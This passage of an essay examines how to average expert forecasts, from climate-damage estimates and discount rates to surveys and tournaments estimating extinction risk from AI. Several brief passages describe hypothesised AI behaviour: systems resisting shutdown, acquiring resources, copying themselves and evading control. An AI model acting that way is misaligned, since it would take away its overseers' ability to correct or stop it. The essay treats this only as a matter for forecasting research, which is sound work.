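The mixture of factual and value disagreements matters because the two call for different averages. Economists have worked this out most clearly for the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. The choice of rate can matter more than the choice of damage estimate. Roughgarden and Schneider found that halving one part of the DICE model's discount rate, from 3% to 1.5%, raised the optimal cuts in emissions more than replacing the experts' middle damage estimates with their high ones.

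In a survey published in 2001, the economist Martin Weitzman asked some 2,160 economists what real interest rate analysts should use for climate projects. The answers ran from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4%. To combine them, Weitzman averaged the present values that the rates imply instead of the rates themselves. The combined rate R for a cost that falls H years from now satisfies

exp(−HR) = average of exp(−Hrᵢ)

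where rᵢ is the rate that economist i gave. Suppose one economist says 1% and another says 7%. A loss of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £368,000 today at 1% and about £900 at 7%. The average is about £184,000, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. At the average rate of 4%, the same loss would be worth only £18,000. The further away the loss, the more the lowest rate dominates. With Weitzman's data, the combined rate falls from 4% for next year to 2.4% for a century ahead and 1.3% for four centuries.

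Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, argue that this calculation suits only one reading of Weitzman's question, in which economists answer with an ethical view of how much the present generation owes to later ones. No future observation can show such a view to be wrong, and asking more economists only measures the disagreement more precisely. Weitzman's average is then defensible but contentious, since a majority vote, for example, would lead to the median rate instead.

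Other economists might have been forecasting future market interest rates. In that case, there is a true value that everyone is trying to estimate, and averaging the forecasts cancels some of the error. If the forecasts are unbiased and independent, the combined rate is approximately

R = r̄ − σ²H/(2n)

where r̄ is the mean forecast, σ is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of forecasters. With a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 12 independent forecasters give a rate of about 3.6% for a century ahead, and 2,000 give almost exactly 4%.

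Freeman and Groom calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from one more ton, under both readings. It is $15.9 per ton of carbon if the answers were ethical views. If they were forecasts, it is about $5.3, even when the whole survey contains no more information than 12 independent experts would provide. It is unclear from Weitzman's wording which reading is right. The phrase "interest rate" suggests markets, but the mention of climate change may have led people to think about ethics.

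However, if most of the economists' forecasts came from two or three theories of long-run growth, the survey might be worth far fewer than 12 independent forecasts. The combined rate would then fall with time much as Weitzman's does. Rival theories therefore behave a little like rival values, except that evidence could eventually decide between the theories.

The best response is to ask about facts and values separately. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues did this in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), which asked experts about each component of the discount rate as well as the overall rate. One component is pure time preference, which gives people's welfare less weight simply because they live later. According to the extracts in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018), the most common answer for this component was zero and the mean was 1.1%. Most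 experts thought the overall rate should reflect both ethics and facts, with more weight on ethics. Although they disagreed about the components, more than three-quarters found an overall rate of 2% acceptable.

Agreement on 2% is useful to a government that needs a rate people will accept, but it is weaker evidence that 2% is correct, because people can accept the same compromise for incompatible reasons. No survey of climate damage described here separates facts from values this thoroughly. If one did, its users could average the estimates of physical and market losses and then apply their own values to the rest.

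### Who is an expert on lost output

*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) discusses Nordhaus's survey under the heading "Survey of non-experts". Keen and colleagues object that most respondents had no training in climate science and that nobody encouraged them to keep to their own fields. The IPCC's 2014 report nevertheless included the survey's mean of 3.6% among its estimates of economic damage. They also complain that Nordhaus played down the scientists' alarm in his summary by stressing that most respondents expected little damage; one respondent had called the likely effect of 3°C of warming "small potatoes".

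The complaint about dilution is fair for the trimmed mean and the median, but less so for the plain mean. The two natural scientists had a ninth of the weight and raised the mean from 2.4% to 3.6%. Keen and colleagues also overstate the gap between the disciplines. They report that the scientists expected 30 times as much damage as the mainstream economists, but the Nordhaus sentence they quote is about the potential for a calamitous outcome. The middle estimates rule out such a ratio, because even the eight lowest of the 18 answers at 3°C average 0.84%, about a fifteenth of the natural scientists' average.

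Economists have a good claim to be the relevant experts on economic output. Howard and Sylvan call them "uniquely qualified" to assess the economic risks of climate change. A climatologist's training does not cover how farmers switch crops, how trade makes up for a failed harvest, or how fast cities can build defences. One atmospheric scientist refused to answer Nordhaus's question and marvelled that economists would try to derive economic loss from a single global temperature. Keen and colleagues quote this reply as a rebuke to economists, but it is also a reason to distrust the figures from the scientists who did answer.

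The stronger criticism of the economists is of their models. In 1991 Nordhaus classified 87% of the American economy as negligibly affected by climate change, mainly because activities such as manufacturing, finance and retail take place indoors. Keen and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 studies behind the IPCC's estimates used the same general method. But floods and fires damage factories, and factory workers need food, power and a habitable city.

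Other studies compare incomes in warm and cold places today and treat the difference as a forecast of what warming will do. Alaska and Maryland have very different climates but similar incomes, which suggests, by this method, that climate matters little. Keen and colleagues reply that trade reduces the effect of local climate on income, and that neither Alaska nor Florida would be nearly as productive without grain from Iowa. Trade gives a region less protection when the climate changes everywhere at once.

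Many of these studies also leave out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ocean current, which affects any average of them. Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, combined 36 estimates from 27 studies and obtained a loss of 1.63% at 3°C, which they raised to 2.04% to allow for omitted damage. They warn that the studies are not independent, since some rely on the same research. They also found no sign in the estimates that damage rises sharply beyond some temperature. This is weak evidence against such a rise, because models without tipping points could hardly produce one.

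Keen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should reject the economists' estimates. That would remove a source of error, but their evidence does not provide a replacement estimate. They cite research finding that heat and humidity in Jakarta would become deadly at 3.8°C of global warming. This is a very good reason to doubt a small estimate of economic loss, but it can't be used to calculate how much the world would produce after people had moved, adapted or died.

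Each discipline can instead answer the part of the question that its own models cover. Keen and colleagues mention a study that did this by adding tipping points to DICE, with probabilities from a survey of scientists who study them. The social cost of carbon rose more than eightfold. Neither the scientists nor the economists had to guess about the other's field, but the result still depends on how DICE converts a tipping point into lost output.

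### Larger surveys of economists

Later surveys have mostly used larger panels instead of mixing disciplines. In 2015 Howard and Sylvan invited everyone they could reach who had published on climate change in a leading economics or environmental economics journal since 1994, and 365 of 1,103 people completed the survey. *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd* (Howard and Sylvan, 2016) analyses their answers and also reports a small survey by M. J. Schauer from 1995. *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (Howard and Sylvan, 2021) covers a survey of a wider group. Howard and Sylvan approached 2,169 economists for it, according to *74% of economists favor drastic action on climate* (Hiar, 2021).

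| Survey | Warming | Mean loss of output | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 18 answers | 3°C by 2090 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Schauer, 10 answers | 2.5°C | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Howard and Sylvan, 2015 | 3°C by 2090 | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Howard and Sylvan, 2021 | 3°C by 2075 | | 5% |

The economists surveyed in 2015 gave a mean estimate of the damage almost three times that of Nordhaus's mixed panel, and not far below the average of the panel's two natural scientists. They also thought a catastrophe more likely. Their median probability that 3°C of warming would permanently cut world income by a quarter or more was 10%, compared with 0.5% in Nordhaus's survey.

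Part of the increase may reflect two decades of research, but the panels were also very different. Nordhaus chose his experts himself, and eight of his ten economists worked mainly outside environmental economics. Everyone in the 2015 survey had published on climate change, and people who were more worried may have been more willing to reply. Even within this group, respondents chosen for articles in general economics journals gave a lower mean loss (7.1%) than those chosen for articles in environmental economics journals (11.5%).

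In each of the first three surveys, the mean is about twice the median. The long upper tail in Nordhaus's results, which came from a panel with two alarmed scientists, appeared again in Howard and Sylvan's survey of several hundred economists. Trimming had much less effect in the larger survey, where dropping the top and bottom 5% of answers lowered the mean only from 10.2% to 8.7%. High estimates in a large panel don't depend on one or two people, although many of the people who gave them may have read the same research.

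Howard and Sylvan had to drop about a quarter of the answers because they were incompatible with the same person's answers to other questions. Someone might expect a loss of 30% but give only a 10% chance of a loss above 25%. This check can reveal confusion, but it can't show who has the better theory. Howard and Sylvan recommend that future surveys include test questions with known answers, as Cooke's method does. Even after 3°C of warming, the forecasts could not be clearly scored, because the loss is measured against what the world would have produced without the warming, which nobody can observe.

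Howard and Sylvan then put the survey's mean damage estimate into a 2013 version of DICE. The social cost of carbon rose from $23 to $113 per ton of carbon dioxide, with a range of $66 to $204 depending on the group of respondents and the shape of the damage function. They recommend that official surveys include natural scientists and report each group's results separately as well as together, so that users can see how much the results depend on who took part.

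The economist Robert Pindyck thinks models like DICE mainly reflect their builders' opinions, so he would rather ask experts about the outcome directly. In *The social cost of carbon revisited*, Pindyck (2019) uses a survey that asks experts how likely various economic outcomes of climate change are. In an earlier version of the proposal, which Howard and Sylvan describe, experts would also say how far emissions must fall to prevent a catastrophic loss. Dividing the value of preventing that loss by the required cut in emissions gives an average cost per ton.

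This approach avoids building one modeller's assumptions into everyone's answer. But each expert has to work through the whole chain from emissions to output in their head, including the parts outside their field. Howard and Sylvan prefer to keep the models and use surveys only for the most uncertain inputs. That makes each expert's task easier, although all the answers then go into a model that may omit something important.

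More recent work uses experts' opinions to correct the published models. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* combines estimates from 20 years of research with a survey in which experts judged the published figures too low because of what the models leave out. When studies that include some of the missing elements are given more weight, the estimated social cost of carbon more than doubles, to $283 per ton of carbon dioxide. Averaging more of the existing models could not have made this correction, because the models share the omissions. The accuracy of the new figure depends on how well the experts judged what is missing.

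## The risk of human extinction from AI

No forecaster can ever have a track record on human extinction from AI, because human extinction has no precedent and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. Experts forecasting the economic damage from climate change can argue from observed losses, since part of that damage has already happened.

Experts also disagree about what advanced AI will be like. Some expect systems more capable than people to pursue goals their developers never intended and to resist attempts to switch them off. Others expect powerful tools that people will be able to correct as problems appear. Averaging the experts' forecasts combines estimates based on both theories into a single number.

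### How researchers arrive at a number

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about events that could end humanity or bring down civilisation. Researchers can extrapolate from past events for asteroids and volcanoes, but 45% of the 66 sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without reference to specific models, data or arguments.

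Even experts who use the same model can reach very different answers. Two analyses of the risk of laboratory research on influenza starting a pandemic used the same simple model, but their probabilities differed by a factor of more than ten million.

For AI, the most common method was to survey experts and take the median. Beard and colleagues found that many of these surveys were done with little concern for the diversity of participants, statistical rigour or measuring uncertainty. They also point out that medians can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three experts give superintelligence a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being built, and give extinction a 1%, 50% and 90% chance if it is. Their overall estimates of the risk are then 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. But the median answer to each of the two questions is 50%, and multiplying these gives 25%.

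Performance weighting, as in Cooke's method, needs test questions that resemble the real one. Beard and colleagues suggest that forecasts of near-term AI milestones might serve as test questions, but they see no obvious way to tell how success at those forecasts relates to success at long-term ones. They prefer structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

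The risk analyst Seth Baum expanded on their review in a reply, which he summarises in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). The probability of existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count, so an analyst needs both the chance of the event and the chance that it is that severe. Surveys about AI use different thresholds. Some ask about extinction, others include a permanent loss of human control, and others ask about the death of a tenth of humanity, so averaging their answers together would make no sense. Baum also noted that the easiest methods to use give the worst results, and that the size of a risk arguably matters only if it affects a decision.

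### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups about the future of AI. One question was how likely it was that machine intelligence far beyond the human level would lead to existential catastrophe. The average answers were 24% among attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking), 18% among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among the most-cited AI researchers, and 6% among members of a Greek AI association.

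The groups had different theories of how to build such a machine. Nearly half of the AGI group thought that copying a human brain in software would help, while none of the most-cited researchers did. The overall average of 18% gave most weight to the two most worried groups, because they made up 115 of the 170 people who replied. Weighting the groups equally would have lowered the average to 14%.

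The research group AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results of the 2023 survey. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers were between 0% and 70%.

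The answers depended on how the question was worded. Other respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment, and their median was 10%. This is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Questions about timing produced an even larger inconsistency. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116.

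Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to reply.

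The choice of respondents can matter more than any method of averaging. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median on almost the same question. Among 59 attendees of a 2026 summit for people who work on existential risk, the median was 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

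Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the theories behind such numbers. The 111 AI experts who replied tended to hold one of two sets of beliefs, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The table gives their average agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
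|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most came from one fellowship programme, so their averages are rough. Field also found that 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to explain AI safety better, but concern could also lead to knowledge, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less about some technical parts of machine learning.

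### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. That year the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, ran a tournament with a different design.

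The Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who had proved unusually accurate on short-term questions in earlier tournaments. The rest were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. The organisers advertised openly, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were far from a random sample of their fields.

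The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations and paid for accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. For questions about the distant future, they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other participants will forecast.

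According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the forecasts for all causes, and a later post by the institute gives those for AI. The expert figures for AI come only from the AI specialists.

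| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |

The 6% and 1% cover extinction from all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics, although people sometimes quote them as estimates of the risk from AI alone. The groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but the relative gap was similar for nuclear war. The experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%). Individuals who gave high risks for one threat also tended to give high risks for the others. Both patterns suggest that much of the disagreement was about how fragile civilisation is in general, rather than about AI in particular.

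The exact figures deserve little trust. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very rare events. Participants in the tournament had thought more about probability, and their answers probably depended less on wording, but nobody tested them the same way. Their background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

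### Four months of argument

Sharing evidence is one way to find out whether a disagreement comes from theory. The tournament's participants did this for four months and were offered money for changing minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

This is consistent with the participants holding different theories, but poor discussion could also explain it. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, participants described slow feedback, hastily written notes and comment threads that were poorly suited to complicated subjects.

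Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. They note that the participants who believed most strongly in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how much risk other participants would see. Forecasters who better predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk.

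That last finding is weak evidence for the lower estimates. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with a typical view has an advantage at predicting the group. In this panel, low estimates of AI risk were typical. A forecaster with a correct minority theory could easily score badly, so reciprocal scoring can't replace checking forecasts against the outcome, which is unknown.

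### Looking for the source of the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed even more strongly. The concerned group, all experts, gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. Existential catastrophe included a collapse from which humanity would not recover, as well as extinction.

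Karger describes the project in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The researchers considered four explanations for the groups' disagreement. The groups might not have engaged with each other's arguments, they might have different expectations about the next few years or about the more distant future, or they might have fundamentally different views of how the world works.

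Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the project, and Karger thinks they came to understand each other well. Poor engagement is therefore an unlikely explanation for their disagreement, and it is more plausible than before that different theories divided people in the larger tournament.

To test the second explanation, participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. Averaged over the answers that the two groups expected, the best question would have narrowed the gap of roughly 25 percentage points between them by only about one point. One of the strongest questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said that a yes would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave a yes only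 a 1% chance. For their beliefs to be consistent, a no would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, so they expected the answer to change their estimate very little.

Karger sees significant evidence for the last two explanations. The groups agreed that AI would probably become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow, including how well governments and other institutions would respond.

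The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the population falling by at least half along with a large drop in wellbeing. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing. However, the longer-term question also covered more outcomes, so timing may explain less of the dispute than it seems to.

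### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

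On questions that researchers could score, the median forecast of participants from all the groups was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend, and even the median was not clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Three of the four questions below are about standard tests of language models, and the fourth is about a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

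| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these were four independent pieces of evidence, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than a single question, which favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

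Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. All these results may mean that specialists expect faster change in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate when change was fast and less accurate when it was slow.

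The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This was a fairly weak test, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. If one forecaster gives such an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 5%, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is only 1.05 to 1 when the event does not occur. Short-term accuracy scores also favour people who expect things to stay as they are, an expectation that is right in most years but fails when a disaster happens.

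Forecasters with strong records are not always sceptical about AI risk. Samotsvety Forecasting, a team whose members had very good results on public forecasting platforms, gave considerably higher estimates of AI risk than the tournament's superforecasters. Its founders recruited partly through social connections and acknowledge that this tilted the team towards effective altruism, so its estimates could reflect who was recruited as well as how skilled they were.

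### Newer panels and a survey of machines

The tournament's forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that can track how opinions change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who answer new questions every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them.

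The experts and superforecasters have since moved closer together on how capable AI will become. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their ratings, given nine months apart, of how important AI will be by 2040. The ten-point scale places electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Each group gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

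Both groups still made cautious near-term forecasts. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours, with an 80% success rate. METR already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model in early May of that year.

In a survey from May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios.

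| AI-caused catastrophe | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Separating the scenarios shows how much of a forecast depends on the speed of progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70% would get an extinction risk of about 4.4% for 2100, and could revise that number as AI develops without asking the experts again. The remaining disagreement was largely about how people would respond to danger. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything on the scale of extinction could happen. AI specialists have no special expertise in whether governments react well to warnings, so other experts may be better able to answer this part of the question.

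Forecasts of catastrophe aren't comparable with forecasts of extinction, because a catastrophe could leave most people alive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average probability of 5% to extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Metaculus can't reward anyone for correctly forecasting extinction, so it has to rely on its users' good faith.

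In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the 1,321 human researchers. Anyone who treated the models as independent experts would conclude that their mean answer of 10.2% was accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

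That conclusion would be badly wrong, because language models learn from much of the same text, including published surveys of this question. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train the models. More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, which could mean that the answers of capable systems reflect information about their own abilities, but Kauk's data don't establish this. Adding the models to a panel of human experts would make the average look more certain while mostly counting old human opinions again.

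### Pooling, separating or weighting the groups

The tournament's two median forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were 3% and 0.38%, and the summary depends on how a user combines them.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Report the groups separately | 3% and 0.38% |
| Arithmetic mean of the two medians | 1.7% |
| Geometric pool of the two medians | 1.1% |
| Weights based on accuracy on all short-term questions | about 1.7% |
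| Weights based on the average probability given to the four AI results | 2.3% |

The arithmetic mean suits experts who hold rival theories, which are given equal chances of being right here, while the geometric pool suits experts who are comparable judges. The follow-up project suggests that the experts' worldviews differ in ways that 50 to 100 hours of work did not remove, so the arithmetic mean is easier to defend. The choice matters much more for the 22 people in that project. Combining forecasts of 20% and 0.12% gives 10% with the arithmetic mean and 1.7% with the geometric pool.

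Neither method justifies the equal weights. If the AI experts get three-quarters of the weight, the tournament's arithmetic mean is 2.3%, and if they get a quarter, it is 1.0%. Keith's objection to weighting views by the number of experts who hold them applies fully here, because the organisers' recruitment decided how many people of each kind took part. The median of everyone's answers has the same problem, because when two groups of equal size give very different answers, adding one member to either group is enough to move the median into that group's range.

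Reporting the groups separately requires no judgement about which model is right, but it assumes that the groups hold different theories. "Expert" and "superforecaster" are only rough labels for theories of AI. Field found both of the main views among AI experts, and researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave answers from one end of the scale to the other. Grouping people by what they expect, such as whether developers will be able to switch off a dangerous system, would be more informative.

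Some decisions may not require combining the two groups' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats. A funder with that choice can act without settling which group is right, as Baum's argument implies. But the groups would disagree about a restriction on AI that is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 1%, so that decision would require weighting their forecasts, as in the Charleston example.

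Weighting by short-term accuracy assumes that a theory that predicts the next few years well will also be right about whether AI could kill everyone. The groups did equally well across all the resolved questions, so this method gives them roughly equal weights. Using only the AI questions would favour the experts, while using only the climate technology questions would favour the superforecasters. The AI questions are clearly more relevant, and the experts' better results on them are a fair reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI will advance. But those results have little bearing on whether a very capable system would turn against people or whether people could stop it, which is where the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed most.

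More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including some about AI's effects on the economy. Those answers should show whether people who forecast accurately eight years ahead hold different views of extinction from people who forecast accurately two years ahead. Even if they do, anyone using their extinction forecasts would have to assume that skill at predicting economic change carries over to an event that none of the forecasters has seen.
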